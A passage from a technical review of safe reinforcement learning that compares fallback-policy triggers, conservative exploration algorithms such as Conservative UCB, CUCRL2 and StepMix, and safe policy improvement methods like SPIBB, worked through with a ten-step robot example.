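With exact estimates, a value-based trigger handles this well. The first step off the path lowers the expected return by 0.025, the second by another 0.213 and the third by another 0.434. With a tolerance of 0.05, the agent allows the first step and blocks the second.

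A critic trained only on recordings from the path has no data on the later steps. If it estimates that the retained policy does equally well everywhere, drifting appears harmless and the trigger never fires.

One solution is to treat unfamiliarity itself as a danger, as TS2C does when its critics disagree. But the retained policy has to take over early. At three metres, the critics may disagree strongly, but the retained policy has only a 20 per cent chance of getting the robot back, because it is as unreliable there as the critics are. The added noise in TS2C's first phase helps because it gives the critics some experience of the area just off the path.

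Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, build the same caution into a method called SOOPER. The retained policy takes over when

cost so far + cautious estimate of future cost ≥ d,

where d is the limit for the episode. The estimate covers the new policy's proposed action followed by the retained policy. It comes from several learned models of the environment, and it includes a penalty wherever their predictions disagree. At first, unfamiliar areas therefore look expensive and the fallback steps in early. As the agent gathers data near the edge of the familiar area, the models come to agree there, and it can go further.

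Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. The proof assumes that the models' uncertainty estimates are accurate and that the retained policy meets the limit in every environment consistent with the initial data. The rule works best for costs that build up gradually. If the only cost is a fall, the cost so far stays at zero until the robot falls, so risks it has already survived don't count towards the limit.

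### Late triggers and repeated switching

Even an accurate trigger can fire too late. In the path example, if the handover takes one step longer than planned, the retained policy takes over at two metres instead of one, and the expected return falls from 0.792 to 0.584. The retained policy cannot recover from some states, such as when a ball is already rolling off the table, so the trigger has to react to the action that leads to such a state.

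Engineers deal with this by looking ahead. The controller in Yang, Islam and colleagues' *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* checks at each time step for upcoming states that may be unrecoverable, and switches before the system can reach one. A rescue can also take too long. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) criticises existing backup controllers for guaranteeing only that the system will recover eventually. It proposes a controller that returns the system to safety in time and works over the largest possible region.

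Repeated switching is risky even when each rescue is likely to work. In the path example with a tolerance of 0.05, the new policy takes one step off the path, the retained policy brings the robot back, and the new policy drifts off again. Five such rounds fill the episode, and the expected return is (0.98 × 0.95)⁵, or 0.699. If the retained policy keeps control after its first rescue, the expected return is 0.792, but the new policy gets much less practice.

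Control engineers usually return control only when the system is well inside the recovery region, so that a small disturbance doesn't immediately trigger another switch. Waiting that long would not help the robot on the path, because it drifts away again even from the safest place, so its new policy has to change. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) retrains the learned controller to avoid unrecoverable actions before giving it back control. SAILR and TS2C use penalties for the same purpose, though these take time to work.

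SOOPER instead trains the new policy in simulated episodes that end when the retained policy would step in. The final reward is a cautious estimate of what the retained policy would earn from that point. The new policy therefore learns to avoid rescues only when it can do better without them. SAILR's penalty, by contrast, is the same however well the retained policy would have done.

### One old policy or two

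The policy that performs the task may not be the right one to rescue it. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, train a separate recovery policy for robot arms. Before online learning, they prepare three components for each simulated task:

- The task policy learns from 20 demonstrations of the task, most of them mediocre.
- The recovery policy learns from 120 demonstrations of getting out of situations close to failure.
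- A model of the environment learns to predict failures from between 20,000 and 200,000 recorded steps that include them.

Online, the task policy keeps training while the other two components stay frozen. Before each action, the model predicts the next few steps under the task policy. If the predicted risk of failure is too high, the recovery policy acts instead. A failure is anything a person has to put right, such as a broken object or a ball out of reach.

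On four simulated tasks, the method reduced the number of episodes with failures by an average of 43.6 per cent compared with the same training without a fallback. The table shows how many such episodes remained over a million training steps, and the results when the team replaced either the failure predictor or the recovery policy.

| Task | Full method | Simpler failure predictor | Planner instead of recovery policy |
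|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a puck within bounds | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Football within bounds | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Pushing a fragile object around a wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Pushing an object past a vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

Looking ahead matters most in football, where a rolling ball can quickly become impossible to recover. The simpler predictor, which estimates risk directly without simulating the next steps, led to nearly twice as many failures there. Even the full method allowed hundreds or thousands of failures per task, which is far too many for a robot that handles real glass.

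On a real robot arm, with 50 training episodes for each of three tasks, failures fell by 73.1 per cent. Li and colleagues also report that performance rose by 11.3 per cent on average, which matches the rise from the method's own starting returns. By the same calculation, returns rose by about 15 per cent without the fallback, from a lower starting point. The returns varied widely, so the experiment supports the claim of fewer failures much better than any claim of faster learning.

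In their theoretical argument, Li and colleagues assume that the recovery policy is very likely to choose a safe action in any state, but an offline-trained policy may fail to do so in unfamiliar states. The 120 recovery demonstrations make the assumption more plausible for states close to failure, few if any of which a policy trained only on successful pushes would have seen. Li and colleagues did not test a frozen copy of the task policy as the rescuer, so it is unclear how much the separate policy adds.

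Other designs also keep the two roles apart. *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024) lets a pretrained policy continue learning on a real machine and uses a verified controller based on the machine's physics as that policy's fallback.

Wendl and colleagues' results suggest that one offline policy can sometimes both perform the task and serve as the fallback. They trained a policy on two million recorded steps of a simulated navigation task, with a safety limit and a penalty for straying from the data. The policy performed reasonably well, and SOOPER used it as the fallback while continuing training online. The agent stayed within the safety limit and ended up performing much better than the original policy. That policy was trained to be cautious from the start, and one trained only for high returns might be a much worse fallback.

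A designer who has only one policy can at least include recoveries in its training data. In Li and colleagues' experiments on a real robot arm, a person took 10 to 20 minutes per task to record each type of demonstration.

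## What "no worse than the baseline" can mean

Suppose a retained policy succeeds in 80 per cent of episodes, and its owner allows online learning as long as the agent never does more than 10 per cent worse. This limit could apply to the total number of successes so far or to the chance of success in each episode. An agent can meet one of these conditions while falling far short of the other.

### Four ways to compare totals

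*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) compares four conditions for an agent that learns online. Each requires that, at every point during learning, the agent's total reward is at least 1 − α times what the baseline would have received, where α is the tolerated loss. The conditions differ in how they measure reward.

One way is to compare policies by their long-run average reward, meaning the reward per step each would earn if it ran forever. This ignores how long a policy takes to settle. Suppose a new heating policy scores 0 a day for its first ten days and 1.0 a day after that, while the old one always scores 0.9. The new policy's long-run average is 1.0, so it counts as better than the old one from the first day, even though it leaves the patients cold for ten days.

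Comparing the rewards that the agent and the baseline actually receive avoids this problem, but no agent can guarantee the result, because even an optimal policy can be unlucky. Suppose the best possible policy for the ten-step robot survives each step with probability 0.99. It fails in 9.6 per cent of episodes, and the retained policy would succeed in 81.7 per cent. If their luck is independent, the optimal policy has about an 8 per cent chance of breaking the condition in the first episode. The designer could add an allowance for bad luck, but it would have to grow with the square root of the number of steps. A condition on actual rewards is more practical in simpler problems, and *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) imposes one on bandits. For instance, if the default option gives a known, fixed reward, the agent can build up a margin that doesn't depend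 on luck.

A third condition compares expected totals, averaged over every way the learning could have gone. The agent can't check this because it learns only once. It could simulate its own learning many times in an estimated model of the environment, but Garcelon and colleagues point out that the error in the result would grow over time. The condition can also hold when some runs are terrible, and a hospital using the agent could get one of those runs. For example, if an agent averages 0.9 in nine learning runs out of ten and 0 in the tenth, its expected return is 0.81, which is above the baseline's 0.8.

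Garcelon and colleagues therefore settle on a conditional expectation. It takes the policies the agent actually ran as given, and averages only over the luck involved in carrying them out. For a task with episodes, the condition is

J(μ₁) + J(μ₂) + … + J(μ_K) ≥ (1 − α) · K · J(π₀) for every K.

The agent can check this by cautiously estimating the return of each policy it has run. Those estimates come from limited data, so an algorithm can guarantee the condition only with high probability.

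Rearranged, the formula limits the early shortfall after K episodes to α · K · J(π₀). For the ten-step robot with α = 0.1, the limit is 8.2 per hundred episodes. It grows with K, so an agent that never improves could lose 8.2 in every hundred episodes indefinitely.

Tasks without episodes are harder because the baseline has to continue from whatever state the learner left it in, and may collect little reward at first. In episodic tasks, the environment resets before each episode.

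### Saving up for failures

The condition on totals comes from work on bandits, which involve only one-step decisions. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, describe a fictional company that wants to try new versions of its web page but can't afford to lose more than 10 per cent of its revenue. They define a budget as the agent's total reward so far minus the required total. The agent may explore as long as the budget stays at or above zero.

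Running the baseline adds to the budget. With a baseline return of 0.8 and a tolerated loss of 10 per cent, the agent needs an average of 0.72 per episode. Each baseline episode therefore saves 0.08, and an episode that fails completely costs 0.72. Nine baseline episodes pay for one total failure:

9 × 0.8 + 0 = 7.2 = 0.9 × 10 × 0.8.

The untrained ten-step robot falls short by less, because it sometimes succeeds. Its return of 0.349 is 0.386 below the required 0.735. Each episode with the retained policy exceeds the required return by 0.082, so five of these make up for one untrained episode.

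A company choosing web pages could accept this trade-off, since its earnings on good days can cover its losses on bad ones. A warehouse that counts dropped parcels might accept it too. A hospital could not, because treating nine patients well doesn't make up for harming the tenth. The owner of a robot that breaks when it fails couldn't accept it either, since a broken robot can't continue learning.

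Even the company should be careful with this condition, because it covers only total revenue. After 900 days with the old page, it would allow 100 days with no revenue. Wu and colleagues' fictional manager needs cash for daily operations, so the condition protects the manager only if the company has kept its earlier earnings.

The condition has to hold at every moment. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) gives a practical reason, which is that a manager who sees losses above an agreed limit will shut the learner down, even if it would eventually have beaten the company's current strategy. The paper extends the condition to problems where the best choice depends on the situation, such as which advertisement to show to a particular user.

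The simplest way to meet the condition is to run the baseline until the budget can cover everything that might go wrong later, and then explore freely. This is expensive, because the agent earns only the baseline's reward during the whole saving period. Wu and colleagues' alternative, Conservative UCB, decides again in every round:

1. It finds the option with the highest plausible reward, given the data so far.
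2. It makes a cautious estimate of what the budget would be after trying that option.
3. It tries the option if the estimate is at least zero, and otherwise runs the baseline.

Bandit researchers measure such losses as regret, the shortfall in reward relative to always choosing the best option. In the worst case, saving first multiplies the regret by a factor on the order of 1/(αμ₀), where μ₀ is the baseline's reward. With α = 0.1 and μ₀ = 0.8, this is 12.5. Conservative UCB adds a term to the regret instead of multiplying it. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case, even if it only has to meet the condition at the end.

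### A floor for every episode

Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, rule out paying for bad episodes with good ones. Their condition is

J(μₖ) ≥ J(π₀) − κ for every episode k,

with high probability over the whole of learning, where κ is the tolerated loss. They give the example of a robot learning to walk, which should not be damaged in any episode, however well the others go.

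Under this condition, the agent can't use surplus return from earlier episodes to offset a loss, so it has to limit its risks within each episode. If the ten-step robot may lose at most 10 per cent of the baseline return, it must get at least 0.735 in every episode. The return is 0.750 if the untrained policy takes one step and the retained policy takes the other nine, which is acceptable, but it falls to 0.689 if the untrained policy takes two. Under the condition on totals, the untrained policy could take all ten steps once the agent had built up enough surplus.

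The floor still applies to an average, though. Suppose that before each episode the agent has a 17 per cent chance of choosing the untrained policy for the whole episode. The expected return before the choice is 0.737, so every episode meets the condition. The budget would allow untrained episodes about as often. The stricter condition prevents long runs of bad episodes, but it can't guarantee that any particular episode goes well.

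An average return can also hide a rare catastrophe, for example when a fall that damages the robot earns 0, the same as a harmless failure to finish. As with TS2C, subtracting a large penalty for damage helps only partly. Suppose each damaged robot subtracts 100 from the return, the retained policy never causes damage and earns 0.8, and the new policy would earn 0.9 before the penalty. With a floor of 0.72, the new policy can lose an average of 0.18 per episode to damage, which allows 18 damaged robots in 10,000 episodes. Some of that damage is allowed only because the new policy performs better otherwise. A designer who wants to limit catastrophes needs a separate limit on their probability, as in SAILR.

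### Certifying a policy from recorded data

Safe policy improvement asks for something different, a new policy that can be trusted before it ever acts. In the form that Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, use, the new policy must satisfy

J(π_new) ≥ J(π₀) − ζ

with probability at least 1 − δ, where ζ is the tolerated loss and δ is the chance that the data are misleading. The baseline π₀ is usually the controller that produced the data. An offline-trained policy is therefore a candidate for this kind of certificate itself, before it becomes the retained policy in online learning.

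*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) lets the user choose a floor for the policy's return and an error rate δ. The algorithm uses a fifth of the recorded episodes to find one promising policy and the rest to test it. If a cautious estimate of its return is above the floor, the algorithm returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the user keeps the baseline.

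The test estimates the new policy's return by reweighting recorded episodes. An episode counts for more if the new policy is more likely to take the recorded actions than the policy that generated them. The weight is the product of the probability ratios for all the steps, so if the new policy is twice as likely to take each of ten recorded actions, the episode gets a weight of 1,024. A few episodes can therefore dominate the estimate.

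In a simulated task where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, the most rigorous version of the test needed 900 recorded episodes to approve an improvement. Limiting how far the candidate could move from the original policy reduced this to 400. Versions that rely on statistical approximations needed less data, though they can exceed the chosen error rate. In practice, the algorithm wrongly approved a policy in fewer than 0.6 per cent of cases in this task and never in the other two, compared with the 5 per cent allowed.

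The separate test data matter because every additional test is another chance to approve a bad policy by luck. This becomes a problem when the user repeats the whole procedure, collecting new data with each approved policy. The original paper put the chance of approving at least one bad policy in k rounds at no more than 2δ, which Thomas's *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (2017) corrects to kδ. With an error rate of δ = 0.05 per test, the corrected limit reaches 100 per cent after twenty rounds. Keeping the total risk at 5 per cent over twenty rounds would require an error rate of 0.25 per cent per test.

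### Copying the baseline where data are thin

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) point out in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* that the amount of data needed for reweighting can grow exponentially with the length of the task. Their method, SPIBB, instead estimates how the environment works and changes the baseline only where the data are plentiful. If an action appears in a state fewer than N times in the data, the new policy takes it exactly as often as the baseline does. The remaining probability goes to the well-observed action with the highest estimated value.

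For example, suppose the baseline takes action A 60 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent and C 10 per cent, and the data contain too few examples of C to judge it. The new policy still takes C 10 per cent of the time, even if C looks terrible, and takes the better of A and B the other 90 per cent.

Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a grid of 25 squares, where the baseline scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. They repeated each experiment 100,000 times with new data and looked at the worst 1 per cent of results. Ordinary offline learning improved on the baseline on average but sometimes produced disastrous policies, because some actions appeared in the data only once or twice and a lucky outcome made them look good. SPIBB mostly avoided such policies, and with larger thresholds it was safe throughout.

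A variant that is allowed to take rarely seen actions less often than the baseline, but never more often, usually did even better. It has no theoretical guarantee. When the data came from a policy that acted at random, the strict version did slightly better, probably because the actions the baseline favours were then no more common in the data than other actions.

The guarantee requires far more data than these experiments used. For the grid, with a discount factor of 0.95, 95 per cent confidence and a tolerated loss of 0.1, the published formula gives a threshold of about 33 million observations per state and action. The experiments used thresholds such as 20, at which the formula allows a loss of more than 100, although no policy can score above 1 in this task. The good results are evidence for the method, but the theorem doesn't explain them. Wienhöft and colleagues prove tighter bounds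 for the same algorithm, in which the required number of observations grows logarithmically with the number of states instead of linearly.

SPIBB also requires the probability that the baseline takes each action, which is easy to get from a frozen network but not from a doctor or a machine operator. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves that a guarantee is still possible when the algorithm estimates these probabilities from the data. But when *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) tested the estimated version of SPIBB on a larger grid, it did noticeably worse in the unluckiest runs.

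Sharma and colleagues' own method doesn't need these probabilities for training. It recommends an action only if that action appears at least N times in the state and its estimated value is at least the baseline's average there:

Q₀(s,a) ≥ V₀(s).

These are the baseline's own values, as the policy improvement theorem requires. Everywhere else, the method follows the baseline. Its bound depends only on the number of well-observed pairs of states and actions. On Laroche and colleagues' grid, the bound would require about 300,000 observations per pair for the same tolerated loss, which is a hundredth of the earlier figure but still a lot.

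On records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure, the method matched the doctors' decisions more than 95 per cent of the time. It was the only method tested whose estimated results were better than the doctors'. Those estimates come from old records, not from treating patients, so they are weak evidence of a medical benefit. But a doctor could review a few suggested changes much more easily than a whole new policy.

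### When the baseline is unsafe

Copying the baseline is only safe if the baseline is safe. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, drop this assumption by adding a shield, a filter that removes dangerous actions. The designer says which states are unsafe and which are the goal, and also has to know which moves between states are possible. The algorithm then does the following:

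1. It uses the recorded data to calculate a range for the probability of each move.
2. For each action, it finds the chance of reaching the goal safely, assuming the worst probabilities in those ranges and the safest possible choices afterwards.
3. It removes actions whose risk is above a chosen limit, from both the new policy and the baseline.
4. It runs SPIBB, using the filtered baseline wherever the data are thin.

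In four simulated tasks with 1,000 repetitions each, the shield helped most when data were scarce. In a Pac-Man-like maze with 118,000 states, the worst 1 per cent of results with the shield were better than the average without it. With plenty of data, the two versions generally performed about equally well.

However, the limit applies to each action separately and does not account for risks the agent has already taken. Suppose the ten-step robot has a limit of 20 per cent and the shield knows the exact probabilities. An untrained action at the first step, followed by retained ones, raises the risk of falling to 25 per cent, so the shield blocks it. By the fifth step, the same sequence has a risk of only 19 per cent because fewer steps remain. The shield allows untrained actions from then on, and a robot that takes all six falls in 51 per cent of episodes.

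### One policy or a whole sequence

SPIBB and Conservative UCB both return to the baseline when the evidence for a change is weak, but their safety requirements cover different policies. An offline method such as SPIBB can consider thousands of bad policies without harming anyone because it only has to certify the one it deploys, and it can leave the baseline in place if it can't certify any. An online method such as Conservative UCB has to account for the performance of every policy it runs, and it must run some uncertain ones to learn anything new.

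An online guarantee also has to remain valid over a long sequence of decisions. Repeating an offline test with the same error rate doesn't ensure this, as Thomas's correction shows. Wu and colleagues make each estimate's margin of error wider than a single test would need. The margin still narrows as observations accumulate, but more slowly. The chance that any margin is ever too narrow then stays below δ, however long the agent learns. CUCRL2 and StepMix, discussed in the next section, extend this approach to tasks with many steps.

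### Jump-start and policy expansion

Neither jump-start reinforcement learning nor policy expansion keeps a budget or checks a floor, so they can meet these conditions only if learning happens to go well. The ten-step robot example shows how much depends on the settings. The table's tolerated loss of 10 per cent gives a floor of 0.735. In the first episode, the condition on totals and the condition on each episode require the same thing, because the agent has no surplus from earlier episodes.

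| Design, with an untrained new policy | Expected return in the first episode | Meets the floor? |
|---|---|---|
| Jump-start, ten stages of one step | 0.750 | Yes |
| Jump-start, two stages of five steps | 0.534 | No |
| JSRL-Random | 0.527 | No |
| Policy expansion, inverse temperature 10, exact critic | 0.615 | No |
| Always the higher value, exact critic | 0.817 | Yes |

With ten short stages, jump-start would meet both conditions throughout training if the new policy learned each step before the next handover. If the handover came too early, the robot would take two unpractised steps and its return would fall to 0.689. The published threshold β could prevent this, but it would have to be set above the floor. Each new unpractised step multiplies the return by 0.90/0.98, so the composite policy would need a return of 0.80 before h could safely fall by one. To choose β, the designer would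 also need to know in advance how bad an unpractised step can be.

Policy expansion fails both conditions in this example, even with an exact critic. A designer could meet the condition on totals by adding a budget. Each episode of policy expansion falls 0.120 below the floor, so three episodes with the retained policy alone would offset two of policy expansion. To meet the condition on each episode, the agent would have to choose the untrained action less often. Always taking the higher-rated action meets both conditions here, but only because the critic is exact.

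No design can meet the condition on actual rewards. The condition on full expectations is easier to test in a simulator than in a hospital, because a simulator lets researchers repeat the whole learning process. The jump-start benchmark repeated it 20 times per task, but its scores come only from the end of training.

Safe policy improvement could still be useful at the end of a jump-start curriculum, when the designer must decide whether to remove the guide. By then the guide takes only the first step or two, so recent episodes closely resemble what the new policy would do alone. If both policies sample actions with known probabilities, the weights in Thomas and colleagues' test involve only those one or two steps and stay moderate, as long as the new policy stays fixed during data collection. The test would certify only the policy that remains after training, so it would not prevent losses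 earlier in training.

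## Algorithms that keep a learner above the baseline

An agent can stay above a floor while it learns by estimating, before each episode, the least reward a policy could plausibly earn. It then uses the new policy only to the extent that this estimate stays above the floor, and uses the retained policy for the rest. CUCRL2 does this to meet the condition on total reward, and StepMix does it to meet the condition on every episode. Like jump-start reinforcement learning, StepMix has the retained policy act first, but it calculates the handover step instead of following a schedule.

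Both algorithms count how often each action in each state led to each next state. They use these counts to derive a range of plausible probabilities for every next state. The *optimistic policy*, which takes the place of the new policy here, is the one that would have the highest return if the most favourable probabilities in those ranges were true. It tends to try rarely tried actions, because their ranges are wide and can make them look promising. This helps learning but is risky, so both algorithms also compute a lower bound on each policy's return, based on unfavourable probabilities.

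### The budget test in CUCRL2

Garcelon and colleagues designed CUCRL2 mainly for tasks without episodes, such as managing a stockroom. The algorithm runs one policy at a time, for a phase of many steps. At the start of each phase it does the following:

1. It updates its ranges with all the data so far, including data from the baseline.
2. It computes the optimistic policy and a lower bound on that policy's average reward.
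3. It adds up the lower bounds for all earlier phases and the coming one.
4. If the total is at least 1 − α times what the baseline would have earned, it runs the optimistic policy. Otherwise it runs the baseline.

Step 3 requires a limit on how long the next phase can last, so CUCRL2 never lets a phase run more than one step longer than the one before. CUCRL2 also assumes the baseline's average reward is known, since a company usually has records of its current policy. Without such records, the algorithm can use a high estimate of the baseline's reward for the requirement and a low estimate for the budget, which makes it more cautious.

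The test is simpler in episodic tasks. With a tolerated loss of 10 per cent, the ten-step robot must complete nine episodes with the retained policy before trying a new one, because the lower bound for an untried policy is zero and those episodes have to offset a possible total failure. Five episodes would be enough to offset the untrained policy's actual shortfall. The other four are needed because that shortfall is not yet known.

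When learning is not divided into episodes, a policy's reward also depends on the state in which it takes over, and CUCRL2 subtracts an allowance for this from its budget in every phase. In Garcelon and colleagues' main experiment, a manager with room for six items decides each month how many to order, and demand is random. The baseline, which refills the stock to four items, earns an average reward of 0.565 per month, compared with 0.603 for the best policy. With a tolerated loss of 10 per cent, each month on the baseline contributes 0.0565 to the budget. The allowance for a baseline phase is 0.651, so the phase has to last 12 months before it produces a net gain.

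The experiment ran for 70,000 steps, and the results are averages over 100 runs. CUCRL2 followed the baseline at first, then alternated between the two policies, and finally behaved like UCRL2, the unconstrained algorithm it builds on. A larger tolerated loss shortened the first period. Over the first 15,000 steps, CUCRL2 always met the condition, while UCRL2 broke it a significant part of the time, especially when the tolerated loss was small. However, UCRL2 learned faster. At one decision per month, 15,000 steps would take 1,250 years, so the method is better suited to tasks with frequent decisions. The researchers also recalculated the lower bounds of past policies with the latest data. This gives a more accurate budget, but their proof about the speed of learning does not cover this change.

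The number of episodes that CUCRL2's episodic version spends on the baseline grows at most logarithmically with the length of training. In tasks without episodes, the time on the baseline can grow with the square root of the number of steps. Between 10,000 and a million steps, a logarithm grows by half, while a square root grows tenfold. Time on the baseline can grow faster without episodes partly because the number of phases can also grow with the square root of the number of steps, and each phase needs its own allowance.

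The proof for tasks without episodes also assumes that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other under every policy. A robot that can break doesn't satisfy this assumption. Even when the assumption holds, the bound depends on how long the slowest policy takes to get between states. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid this dependence.

### StepMix, a jump-start with a floor

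StepMix is the algorithm that Li and colleagues propose for the condition on every episode. The designer sets a floor γ for the expected return, and the algorithm does not need to know what the baseline earns. Before each episode, it does the following:

1. It updates its table and computes the optimistic policy.
2. It forms H + 1 candidates. Candidate h follows the baseline for the first h steps and the optimistic policy for the rest, so candidate H is the baseline itself.
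3. It computes a lower bound Lₕ on each candidate's return.
4. It finds the smallest h for which Lₕ is at least γ.

If that h is zero, the optimistic policy runs alone. If no candidate passes, the agent runs the baseline and collects more data. In all other cases, candidate h passes but candidate h − 1 does not, and StepMix mixes the two. They differ only at step h, where the optimistic policy acts with probability

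ρ = (Lₕ − γ) / (Lₕ − Lₕ₋₁).

Suppose the ten-step robot has a floor of 0.70 and the lower bounds are exact. With the untrained policy, candidate 9 earns 0.750 and candidate 8 earns 0.689, so h is 9 and

ρ = (0.750 − 0.70) / (0.750 − 0.689) ≈ 0.82.

The retained policy takes the first eight steps. At step 9 the new policy acts with probability 0.82, and it always takes step 10. The expected return is exactly 0.70. If the new policy improves to 0.95 per step, h falls to 6, and at 0.965 it can act alone.

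At 0.965 per step, the new policy is still worse than the retained one. StepMix picks the smallest h that meets the floor, so it gives the new policy as much control as the tolerated loss allows. In practice the lower bounds are below the true returns, so the agent usually earns more than the floor. With a full table, the optimistic policy would also stop choosing the worse actions. But a designer who sets a low floor should expect lower returns while the new policy is worse than the retained one.

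The mixture also lets the agent try actions it has no data on. Suppose the robot has run only the retained policy, and the lower bound for that policy has reached 0.75. If the optimistic policy proposes an untried action at step 10, StepMix has to treat it as always leading to a fall, so L₉ is zero. The robot then takes the action with probability 0.05/0.75, or about 7 per cent. If the action succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the mixture's true expected return is 0.813, compared with 0.817 for the retained policy. Each trial adds data, and as the lower bound for the action rises, the robot can take it more often.

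StepMix's candidates have the same form as the composite policy in jump-start reinforcement learning, but the two methods choose h differently. Jump-start lowers h after comparing the agent's results with its earlier ones, so it detects a premature handover only when returns fall. StepMix calculates the lower bound before the episode and compares it with a fixed floor. It can also raise h again when the optimistic policy changes, or stop between two values of h.

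### EpsMix, one draw per episode

Li and colleagues' other algorithm, EpsMix, makes a single random choice before each episode and then runs either the baseline or the optimistic policy from start to finish. It sets the probabilities so that the average of the two lower bounds equals the floor. For the ten-step robot with exact bounds, the untrained policy would get 25 per cent of the episodes, since

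0.25 × 0.349 + 0.75 × 0.817 = 0.70.

Both algorithms therefore have the same expected return before the draw, but a bad draw is much worse in EpsMix. One EpsMix episode in four has a success rate of 35 per cent, while the worse outcome of StepMix's draw at step 9 still has a success rate of 69 per cent. For this reason, Li and colleagues call EpsMix less conservative, although it meets the condition once the expectation includes the draw.

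Under EpsMix, the untrained policy takes about 1.6 steps per episode on average, compared with 1.5 under StepMix. These steps are spread over the whole task, while StepMix confines them to the last two steps. This advantage may be why EpsMix learned slightly faster in the experiments.

### The price of caution

StepMix keeps its return at or above the floor γ with probability at least 1 − δ, because all the lower bounds are valid at once with at least that probability. The two mixed candidates differ at only one step, so the mixture's return is exactly the weighted average of their returns. The weights make the average of the lower bounds equal to γ, so when the bounds are valid, the mixture's return is at least γ.

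Proving that the agent doesn't stay with the baseline forever is harder. Whenever the optimistic policy doesn't run alone for an episode, the lower bound for the policy that does run is at most γ, which is below the baseline's return by at least the tolerated loss κ. But replacing the end of the baseline with the best possible actions can't make it worse. The bound must therefore be at least κ too low because of missing data, and the episode supplies some of that data. The total uncertainty of this kind is limited, so this can happen in only a limited number of episodes.

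With S states, A actions and K episodes, the regret of StepMix is at most of the order of

√(H³SAK) + H³S²A + H³SA · Δ₀ · (1/κ² + S/κ),

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here Δ₀ is the difference between the best possible return and the baseline's. The first term is the best that any algorithm can achieve even without a floor, and the last is the price of caution. Since the last term grows at most logarithmically with K, it matters less and less over a long training run. Halving the tolerated loss can quadruple it.

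Earlier algorithms for general safety constraints, such as OptPess-LP and DOPE, have regret bounds in which the term that grows with K is multiplied by 1/κ. For the ten-step robot with a floor of 0.70, κ is 0.117, so that term is multiplied by 8.5 however large K becomes.

Yang, Wu and colleagues proved in 2022 that any algorithm must incur extra regret of order H³SA · Δ₀/(κ(κ + Δ₀)), even under the weaker condition on totals. Li and colleagues describe their term as matching this lower bound up to a constant. However, the main parts of the two expressions differ by a factor of (κ + Δ₀)/κ, which is large when the tolerated loss is much smaller than the possible improvement.

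The formula also shows why the tolerated loss must be above zero. If the floor equals the baseline's own return, a lower bound based on limited data will almost always be below it, even for the baseline, so no candidate passes and the agent never tries anything new. A floor of zero permits every policy, because rewards are never negative here. StepMix then becomes an ordinary optimistic learner and loses nothing to caution.

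For the ten-step robot, with two states (standing and fallen) and two actions, the published limit on the number of cautious episodes is above 10²⁰. The limit guarantees that the cautious episodes eventually end, but it can't be used to estimate how long a real project would have to wait.

### A baseline learned from recordings

So far the baseline has been a policy known to perform above the floor. An offline-trained policy may fall below it, even if the controller that produced the recordings did not. Li and colleagues therefore also analyse the whole process, from the recordings to the end of online learning.

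They train the baseline with an offline algorithm that subtracts a penalty from the value of rarely recorded actions. If the recorded controller earns J(μ), the number of recorded episodes must be of the order of

H⁵SA / (J(μ) − γ)².

With high probability, the trained policy then earns at least the midpoint between J(μ) and the floor, so offline learning uses up at most half of the tolerated loss and leaves the rest for online exploration. StepMix's guarantee still holds, but because κ is now half as large, the extra regret from caution can be about four times as high.

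If the recorded controller of the ten-step robot earns 0.817 and the floor is 0.70, the trained policy earns at least 0.759. The formula gives 29 million episodes to guarantee this, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Doubling the length of the task would multiply that number by 32. As with safe policy improvement, experiments needed far less data than the theory requires. Li and colleagues used 5,000 and 8,000 recorded episodes of a three-step task with a floor of 2.2, and both algorithms did about as well as when they were given a baseline. With more recordings, the algorithms started from a better baseline and reached the best policy sooner.

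### Tests in very small environments

The other experiments are also tiny. The main one has five states, five actions and three steps per episode, with random rewards and transition probabilities. The baseline chooses actions at random but favours the better ones. Over ten runs per setting, StepMix and EpsMix always stayed above the floor and reached the best policy. An unconstrained algorithm, BPI-UCBVI, also reached the best policy but fell below the floor in early episodes. A higher floor delayed learning, and a better baseline improved the results throughout.

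Li and colleagues then compared their two algorithms, StepMix and EpsMix, with DOPE and OptPess-LP in an environment with four states and two actions. Because DOPE and OptPess-LP limit a separate cost instead of the return, the researchers defined the cost of an action as the reward it missed. All four algorithms began with the baseline, and none fell below the floor. DOPE left the baseline first, but it explored less efficiently and had much higher regret than StepMix and EpsMix. OptPess-LP never left the baseline.

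OptPess-LP's average regret provably goes to zero eventually, but the algorithm learned nothing useful during the experiment. Its perfect safety record came entirely from the baseline. Violation counts are therefore hard to interpret without also measuring how much the agent has improved.

### From tables to neural networks

These proofs rely on conditions that a robot with a camera and a neural network doesn't meet, most obviously a finite table of states. A camera almost never produces exactly the same image twice, so every state would look new, every lower bound would be close to zero, and StepMix would run the baseline forever.

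The lower bounds also have to be valid for every state and action at once, which makes them very loose. With the published formula and 95 per cent confidence, the ten-step robot would run the retained policy alone for more than nine million episodes before its lower bound reached the floor of 0.70. Counting successes would show after about 110 episodes that the policy clears the floor. Part of the difference is that the formula allows for returns of up to 10, while the robot never earns more than 1. Uncertainty estimates from neural networks are often narrow enough to be useful, but they come without a guarantee.

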